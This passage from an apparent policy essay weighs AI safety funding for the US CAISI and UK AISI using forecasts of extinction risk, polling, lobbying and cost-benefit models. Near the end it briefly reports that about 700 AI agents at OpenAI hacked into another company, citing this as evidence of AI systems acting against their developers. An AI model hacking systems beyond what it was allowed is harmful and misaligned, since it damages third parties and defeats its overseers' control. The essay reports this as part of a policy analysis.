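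The reply is weaker for very expensive programmes. Shulman and Thornley cite the switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy as a measure that costs more than any single country would gain but is worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. An AI programme costing 1% of GDP might be another if the risk is near 1%, because at that risk Jones's model gives an optimal budget of zero for the United States alone once it counts the full cost. Free riding could help explain why no government has started a programme of that size, but it doesn't explain why CAISI gets only $10 million.

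It also predicts the wrong pattern between countries. A large country keeps more of the benefit of its own spending, so it should be more willing to pay. But AISI's existing plan costs about $1.13 per person in Britain, while CAISI's appropriation is about 3 cents per American. Britain spends almost 40 times as much per head, even though Britons are a much smaller share than Americans of the people this spending protects.

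If either country is free riding, it is the United States. Transformer notes that the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. British taxpayers are therefore helping to make American products safer for Americans. This doesn't show that Congress keeps CAISI small because it expects Britain to do the work.

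### Companies and rivalry with China

A safer world would benefit nearly everyone, but each person's share is too small to justify spending much time or money campaigning for it. A company that stands to lose sales has a much stronger reason to act. This imbalance gives organised businesses an advantage in many fields. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a well-documented example in AI policy.

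*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

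CAISI is part of the department that approved those sales, so the episode shows that a company can influence the officials above CAISI. But the episode concerned exports, not funding for safety testing. Companies have much less reason to fight a $10 million office that tests their models by voluntary agreement than to fight a law that could keep a product off the market. Lobbying is therefore a more convincing explanation for weak rules than for small budgets.

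Similarly, officials who fear losing the AI race to China may resist anything that slows American developers, such as compulsory tests before release. But a bigger budget for voluntary testing needn't slow them, and CAISI's work includes assessing Chinese models. The administration's readiness to sell advanced chips to China also suggests that rivalry doesn't always decide its AI policy.

Not all businesses oppose a larger public role. Companies were among the signatories of the April letter asking Congress to increase NIST's AI funding. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models. Lau and colleagues report that, after the midterm elections, a group of business leaders called the Leadership Now Project proposed compulsory reporting of AI incidents, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

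This support has limits, because signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company, and voluntary testing may help it argue that stricter laws are unnecessary. The Leadership Now Project also speaks for business leaders in general, who may want protection from AI developers. Still, the companies that CAISI tests don't appear to be the main obstacle to increasing its budget by a few tens of millions of dollars.

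### The White House and CAISI

The clearest political interference with CAISI in 2026 came from the administration. In April, according to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

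The centre also had little say in the largest decisions. Transformer reports that when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities. But the tests appear to have had little effect on the result.

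Transformer may be more sympathetic than most outlets to a stronger CAISI because its main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work. However, the director's removal and the end of published assessments are matters of fact, and both make it harder for the public and Congress to judge what the centre achieves. Without published results, the centre will also struggle to show that it deserves more money.

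Yet the same administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's by more than half, which hostility to the centre's existence can't explain. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told House members in January that writing CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's AI agenda. He also said the centre should concentrate on technical standards. The administration seems willing to pay for CAISI as long as it can control who runs it, what it works on and what it publishes.

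More money alone wouldn't change this, because neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on CAISI's findings, and its duties have no basis in law. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds it more influential. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

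Members of Congress have considered ways to protect CAISI from the White House. Obernolte's bill would write the centre into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million for CAISI and have the centre license independent auditors of AI models. Members of both parties supported the money, but most Democrats rejected a provision that would have overridden state AI laws, and that dispute nearly ended the bill's chances in the present Congress.

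### What voters said about AI in November 2026

The midterm elections should have changed the minds of any legislators who neglected AI because they thought voters had no interest in it. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good.

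These answers don't show that voters want safety spending. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, and in polling earlier in the year CBS News traced such opposition to worries about the environment and resources. Voters who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion about testing models for dangerous abilities.

AI was also far from voters' main concern. CBS News (2026) reports from the exit polls that voters most often chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Roughly nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of government corruption, so voters evidently call an issue a major factor quite readily. Most Republicans opposed data centres in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue may have changed fewer votes than the headline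 figures suggest.

Local ballot measures also need careful interpretation. Measures to restrict data centres won in the vast majority of cases, but 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some were outright bans, while others dealt with zoning or required approval for new sites. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban on data centres and has reason to play down the results, but its count shows that the vote was less national than it looked.

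Politicians have nevertheless responded. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers, have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales to China.

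Most of this activity concerns rules and oversight, not larger budgets for testing. The caucus also plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them, by assessing the causes and advising Congress. This could be useful, but like the disaster relief that Healy and Malhotra found voters reward, it begins after something has gone wrong.

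## The case that the risk estimates cannot carry the calculation

Legislators might also keep budgets small because they doubt the probabilities behind the calculations. Some critics think an AI catastrophe is far less likely than the 1% that Jones takes as his benchmark. Others think nobody can estimate the probability reliably enough to multiply it by the value of a life. The first criticism lowers the ceiling on justified spending, though it may still be well above what governments now spend, while the second means that no ceiling can be calculated.

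### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The best-known low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The online post's figure of $299 million a year also uses forecasts from this tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 169 participants, fewer than the online post's "over 200". About half were superforecasters. The rest were domain experts, who typically worked on these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

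Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. FRI later merged the teams so the two groups could argue with each other before revising their forecasts.

Forecasting contests normally reward accurate predictions, but nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, and few people would wait until 2100 for one. For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which gave the highest scores to participants who best predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. FRI also gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast well.

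Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others believe, which helps only if the others are roughly right. The participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk, and superforecasters outscored experts. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

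The table gives each group's median forecast of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which FRI defined as a population below 5,000. The last two columns use simple multiplication and assume 342 million Americans, $10 million a life and no discounting.

| Forecast | Chance of extinction | Expected American deaths | Ceiling for removing the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 342 | $3.4 billion |
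| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 103,000 | $1 trillion |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.3 million | $13 trillion |
| Domain experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 68,000 | $680 billion |
| Domain experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 3.8 million | $38 trillion |
| Domain experts, by 2100 | 3% | 10.3 million | $103 trillion |

The ceilings for 2050 and 2100 are too high, because a government would discount deaths that far in the future and many Americans alive today will have died of other causes by then. The two largest ceilings also exceed a year of American GDP, so they need the correction for large risks.

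### What the low forecasts justify

Even the lowest forecast would justify spending up to $3.4 billion over about eight years, but only if that spending removed the whole risk. Spread evenly, that is a little over $400 million a year, or about 40 times CAISI's yearly budget.

On this forecast, a year of CAISI's work pays for itself if it removes 1 part in 342 of the risk up to 2030, compared with 1 part in 3.4 million at Jones's 1%. With the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, CAISI would have to remove about 3% of the risk every year.

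British spending looks harder to justify. If the chance of extinction by 2030 is 0.0001%, Britain's expected loss is 69 lives. At HSE's value of £2.264 million per life, preventing that loss would be worth £156 million, which is less than the £240 million cost of AISI's four-year plan. The plan would therefore fail a cost-benefit test if its only purpose were to prevent extinction by 2030. On the superforecasters' figure for 2050, eliminating the risk to Britain would be worth about £47 billion before discounting, so a year of AISI's work would have to remove only about 1/780 of the risk to justify its cost.

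The superforecasters also attributed most of the near-term risk to disasters short of extinction. They gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, a hundred times their figure for extinction. If such a disaster killed exactly a tenth, expected deaths would be ten times those from extinction, and the ceilings would rise to $34 billion for the United States and £1.6 billion for Britain.

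Under the low forecasts, programmes that cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year are not justified. Spending 1% of American GDP for a decade breaks even only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, which is three times the entire risk that superforecasters estimated for the period before 2050. The low forecasts are also far below the initial risk at which any spending is justified in Jones's model with its costs fully counted.

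Yet Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among several catastrophic risks. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything, and after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of that money to nuclear risk. They were dividing a fixed amount each time, so their answers don't show whether they wanted the total to rise.

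### Forecasts since 2022

The superforecasters' low figures partly reflected an expectation that AI would develop slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they saw only a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI cheap enough to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate only matched Jones's benchmark, and it covered a much longer period than his two decades.

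They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves, perhaps with AI's help. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argues similarly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where a single misplaced piece ruins the model. Faster progress in AI weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a system that can design a virus still has to get somebody or something to make and spread it.

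Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

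These errors are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, but a weaker reason to prefer the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Participants who did well on the questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks.

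The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

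If the calculation uses only the 2030 figures and assumes that exactly one in ten people die, the ceiling for the United States is about $270 billion with slow progress and $3.4 trillion with rapid progress. Even the lower figure is eight times the ceiling from the superforecasters' comparable forecast in 2022.

Surveys of AI researchers produce higher numbers. The research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the median had risen to 10% by December 2024, with a mean of 18.3%, in a survey AI Impacts published in September 2026. Some people who build AI systems are at least as worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance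 AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

The survey answers don't fit directly into a calculation of statistical lives because the question set no date and included disempowerment, which people might survive. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for researchers to invite.

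### Numbers without a record behind them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using any of these figures, low or high. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they consider three possible grounds for trusting a probability and argue that none applies to estimates of AI extinction risk.

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as car insurers do when they count accidents among drivers of the same age. No past civilisation is known to have built advanced AI, so forecasters have to use a substitute class, and their estimates vary greatly depending on which one they choose. Past technologies haven't killed everyone, but many animal species have died out after a more capable species arrived.

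Researchers can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened if they have a tested theory from which to calculate it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids without having seen one destroy a civilisation, because they can observe asteroids and know how they move. AI researchers have arguments about how an AI system might come to seek power, but they have no comparable theory for calculating how often it would succeed.

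That leaves the judgement of people who have forecast well before. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two, and success at those doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters. If the forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, compared with 99% if the true risk of each is 1 in 10,000. Seeing none of them happen would therefore be only modest evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated the risk a hundredfold.

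Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. A 10% forecast of extinction within a decade is hard to disprove, because people who said 10% and people who said 0.0001% would both expect ten years to pass safely.

Some of the tournament's organizers had similar worries. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments were poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Afterwards, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of argument had barely changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated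 how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when no result will soon prove them wrong.

A smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through their disagreement together. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. A spending ceiling calculated from the first figure would be more than 160 times as high as one calculated from the second.

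### How the question changes the answer

How researchers ask for a probability can affect the estimate more than whom they ask. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points to a survey of the public in the tournament report. When FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, since experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect would matter, because the full one would cut the American ceiling for a 1% risk from $34 trillion to $34 million, about three years of CAISI's budget.

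AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098.

The estimate also depends on whether the answers are summarised by their median or their mean. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, but in the first round one of them answered 21.9% and at least one answered exactly zero, according to a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Among 88 people, a single answer of 21.9% would lift the mean to about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median. Using that mean would raise the American ceiling from $3.4 billion to $8.5 trillion. Using the median prevents one extreme answer from having this effect, but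 it also discards any information that only the few worried forecasters have.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Parts of that movement have long treated AI as a leading danger. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are evidently not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the talks began.

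Selection can also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

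Agreement on a figure doesn't make it reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same published writing, so their answers aren't independent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also chose 10% for extinction within a decade. In the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls that "not an unreasonable estimate" and says nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

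### What critics would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about extinction, including the belief that the risk is negligible, and they oppose very costly measures that only a high probability would justify. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they emphasize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source. They also want governments to learn more about AI's dangers, for example by collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

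Britain's new spending on cyber defence and biosecurity would fit this advice, since it has uses beyond AI. Testing institutes fit it too, because they produce evidence about what AI systems can do. A programme costing 1% of GDP fits much less well, because its size is based on the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Under their approach, a government would fund only measures with other benefits, so it would neglect work that matters only in the worst case, such as research on controlling systems far more capable than today's. It could not decide how much such work is worth without at least a rough idea of how likely the worst case is.

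Economists have raised related doubts about other disasters. They can check predictions about floods and storms against long records of damage. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review of studies of such disasters in which the median benefit was about four times the cost. Global catastrophes have no such records, so most studies of them depend on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion. The same article cites Luke Kemp and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that multiplying probabilities by losses is an inadequate way to assess catastrophic climate change.

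In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason for caution. He considered climate damage that might reduce consumption almost to nothing. If the probability of ever worse outcomes shrinks too slowly, and the harm from lost consumption has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up nearly everything to reduce the risk slightly. Economists can avoid that result by setting a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends largely on the limit they choose.

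The value of a statistical life (VSL) limits the results of calculations about AI by assigning a finite cost to death. The results may still be inaccurate, because nobody has observed how much a whole society would pay to avoid its own end.

### Choosing a budget without a firm probability

A government has to choose a budget even if it refuses to estimate the risk, and every budget is consistent with some beliefs about the risk and not others. If Congress refused CAISI a second $10 million on cost-benefit grounds, it would be judging that the money would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than about 3 in a billion. A member could judge this because they think the danger is remote, or because they think it is serious but testing is useless.

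The implied figure is still only an inference from the budget. When Congress mostly repeats last year's amount, it may not have judged AI risk at all. Having to choose also doesn't make any forecast more accurate, so this reply shows only that ignoring the risk is a choice that also needs defending.

Another reply is that unreliable estimates may be too low. Forecasters have recently guessed both too low and too high on easier questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they underestimated how well AI systems would do on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but overestimated how well they would do on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where the median forecast was 88% and the final score was 81%.

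Even a modest chance that the more pessimistic forecasters are right has a large effect on the spending ceiling, so doubt about which forecasters to trust doesn't justify using the lowest estimate. Suppose an official gives 90% weight to the superforecasters' 0.03% for 2050 and 10% weight to the experts' 1.1%. The combined estimate is about 0.14%, more than four times the superforecasters' figure.

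But the 90% and 10% are also invented, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them as well. And errors don't necessarily cancel. A probability can't be less than zero, so if the true risk is 1 in a million, careless answers can raise the average a lot but can barely lower it. Officials who pick the highest estimates from a long list of possible disasters will also tend to pick the ones whose risks forecasters have exaggerated.

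Break-even analysis avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no exact probability. It works best when the threshold is far below every serious estimate. CAISI's threshold of 3 in a billion meets this condition, since even the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is more than 300 times as large.

The method is much less helpful for a programme costing 1% of GDP. The required cut of 0.09 percentage points is more than the entire risk that the superforecasters estimate up to 2050, but only about a twelfth of the experts' estimate. An official would have to decide which group to believe, and the record of short-run forecasts gives little reason to prefer either. Even for CAISI, someone has to judge what share of the risk its testing removes, and that judgement may be as uncertain as the probability.

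### The problem of imagined disasters

Critics can reply that this reasoning would fund protection against almost anything. Few people could prove that the chance of an alien invasion in the coming years is below 3 in a billion. If the government had to fund protection against whatever it couldn't rule out, it would have to fund a $10 million-a-year office to prepare for an invasion. It would also have to fund an office for every other disaster that somebody could describe, and 31,000 such offices would cost 1% of GDP.

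The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in a 2015 paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't decide about each one separately. Paying to avert one changes how much it is worth paying to avert the next, so the best plan might leave some dangers unaddressed even if every project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. A break-even test for a single budget leaves out this interaction. The effect is negligible for a budget of CAISI's size, but it would matter for several programmes that each cost 1% of GDP or more.

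Spending could also increase the risk. With no evidence about aliens, an office that sent signals into space would be as likely to attract an attack as to prevent one, so its expected benefit might be zero or negative. A threshold of 3 in a billion is easy to meet only if there is some reason to think that the spending lowers the risk.

Concern about AI safety rests on more than an imagined disaster. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company this summer, so researchers can already study AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Testers can also measure whether a new model is better at hacking or biology than the last one. This evidence doesn't establish the probability of extinction, but a testing office can examine these behaviors and abilities, and developers can act on what it finds.

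The evidence is also much better for smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%. At $10 million a life, preventing 50 deaths is worth $500 million, or 50 years of CAISI's present budget.

The case for spending on cybercrime doesn't require a forecast, because victims already report their losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and CAISI would cover its cost by preventing 1/2,100 of that amount in a year. An official could approve its budget on those grounds while giving no weight to extinction. The same argument couldn't support $310 billion a year, which is nearly 15 times all the reported losses.

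## The case that more money would buy little safety

A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still oppose a larger safety budget. In the example of the town below the dam, optimal spending fell to zero when repairs became too expensive, even though the dam was just as dangerous. On this view, a budget should depend on how much an extra dollar would achieve, and nobody has shown that an extra dollar spent on AI safety would achieve much.

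### When the best budget is zero

Jones works out when his own model recommends spending nothing. Later dollars always remove less risk than the first, so this happens when the first dollar buys no more than a dollar's worth of safety. The calculation below uses his baseline numbers.

- Americans would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the risk that spending can eliminate.
- A full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to a tenth of a year's GDP, so it would eliminate about a twentieth of the removable risk.
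- A twentieth of 60% is 3%, so the safety is worth 3% of a year's GDP. Jones sets this against the 1% of income that people give up, which makes each dollar appear to buy three dollars' worth of safety.

In general, some spending is worthwhile only if

*ξ* × *T* × WTP > 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the length of the dangerous period in years, and WTP is willingness to pay as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If any one of them were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. This would happen if a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, or if money could remove only a tenth of the total risk instead of half.

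If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, Jones's best budget is still 7.2% of GDP a year. By the same formula, the budget falls sharply to zero as that share drops to about 15%.

The test is too easy to pass because it includes only a tenth of the cost of ten years of spending. Including the full cost cancels *T* and lowers the product to 0.3, or to 0.42 without the straight-line approximation. At a 1% risk, spending a year's GDP would have to eliminate about 80% of the removable risk for any spending to be worthwhile. At a 5% risk, the first dollar buys safety worth about $2.10, so the best budget is zero if spending is less than about half as effective as Jones assumes.

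A result from information security also limits how much can be worth spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 study by Gordon and Loeb of how much a company should pay to prevent a data breach. Under broad assumptions, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and it is often far smaller. Jones's risk curve has the same property once all costs are included. Ignoring the falling value of extra income, if the first dollar buys *m* dollars' worth of safety, the best budget is ln(*m*)/*m* of the spending ceiling, a fraction that never exceeds about 37%.

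| Value of the safety that the first dollar buys | Best budget as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% |
| $1.50 | 27% |
| $2.70 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

The share of GDP worth spending falls again when spending is highly effective, because a modest sum then removes most of the risk. In Jones's baseline the ceiling is 60% of a year's GDP, so no assumption about effectiveness could justify spending more than about 2.2% of GDP a year over ten years, which is a seventh of his published answer.

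The table still doesn't justify present budgets. Even if the first dollar bought only $100 of safety, the best American budget would be about $86 billion a year. On a smooth curve like Jones's, a budget of a few million dollars is almost never the best one. It could be if there are only a few useful projects to fund.

### What anyone knows about effectiveness

Jones offers no evidence for his effectiveness figures. He writes that the figure in his rough estimate "seems plausible", and the closing list of open questions in his July 2025 slides includes what evidence exists on how effective such spending is.

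Two economists who commented on Jones's paper raised the same difficulty. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put question marks beside the effectiveness figure in his slides, Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, which are dated 2023 although they discuss Jones's 2025 model. He noted that people knew what they were paying for during Covid, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so a government may be unable to buy safety separately.

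Lashkari also compared AI with climate change. He put current American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP, which is close to the 1% Jones recommends for AI. But a government that wants lower emissions can pay for wind farms and insulation, and engineers can calculate roughly how much each will reduce them.

Asteroids are a closer comparison, because a large one could also kill everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that the technology for deflecting them is better, and better defined, than anything available for AI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Nobody can run an equally clear test of whether a safety technique would restrain a system far more capable than today's.

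Chevalier then calculates what this protection cost the United States. The yearly risk of an asteroid collision fatal to the country or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million. If the programme halved that risk for ten years, it prevented about 4,000 expected American deaths for roughly $3 billion, or $0.75 million each. Chevalier calls the halving a guess, but $0.75 million is a tenth of the value of a life ten years from now in Jones's model, $7.5 million. Congress therefore seems to underspend even when the technology works, so doubts about effectiveness probably don't fully explain small AI budgets.

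Safety spending might also do harm. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and observed that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. For example, a technique that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the sales pay for a more powerful successor. If such effects are large, Jones's curve should show risk rising with spending for part of the budget.

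There are also reasons to expect good returns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come early and competitors share the benefits. Economists use the same argument to justify public grants for basic science. The argument is weaker for the many projects that make small improvements to established techniques.

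Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. The field could double if a few percent of AI researchers switched to it, and it probably has cheap projects that nobody has tried. But the low share might also mean that researchers looked at safety and saw few problems they knew how to work on.

### People, models and computing power

How much extra money a field can use well, its absorptive capacity, depends first on people, and CAISI competes with companies for them. According to FedScoop, Kratsios wants the centre to attract experts for "tours of duty" and said this takes resources. Difficulty in recruiting is a reason to raise CAISI's budget if Congress lets it spend more on salaries, but if pay rules prevent that, much of the extra money would be spent on other things.

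CAISI has hired good people on a small budget. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and a little over three times its staff, so it has nearly twice as much money per employee. AISI spends some of that money on computing power and outside research.

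AISI's growth is decent evidence that a government can turn tens of millions of pounds a year into a working laboratory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is organised like a start-up. An institute with a hundred times the budget would need thousands of such people. Many people with those skills now work for the companies it would test, and nobody knows how many would leave to join it.

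Even the next few million dollars may have only a modest effect at CAISI. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that increasing the centre's budget to $20 million would let it do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more often.

More money would buy AISI and CAISI computing power, but both would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers could still ignore what testers find. Gilson reports that Jones sees the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. A company that thinks this way may release a model despite a warning from even a well-funded office, so legal powers would do more than funding to prevent this.

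Institutes take years to recruit and train staff, so a government that waited for better evidence might be unable to spend a large sum well once the returns were certain. In Gan's model, early research also helps for longer, because safety knowledge accumulates and keeps lowering the danger. A plan that pays for most of the research at the start comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested.

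### The applications that AISI turned down

If extra money would buy little safety, funders should be running out of good projects. The first round of the Alignment Project gives some evidence on this. UK AISI reports receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team quality, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

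AISI awarded about £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. Funding the other 41 finalists at that average would have cost another £18 million. Many of them were probably worth funding, because they had passed the first assessment and AISI's team had helped all the finalists improve their plans and budgets. But AISI hasn't published the reviewers' scores, and the board may have rejected some on merit. It is also unknown how many of the roughly 700 applications that failed at the first stage contained good ideas.

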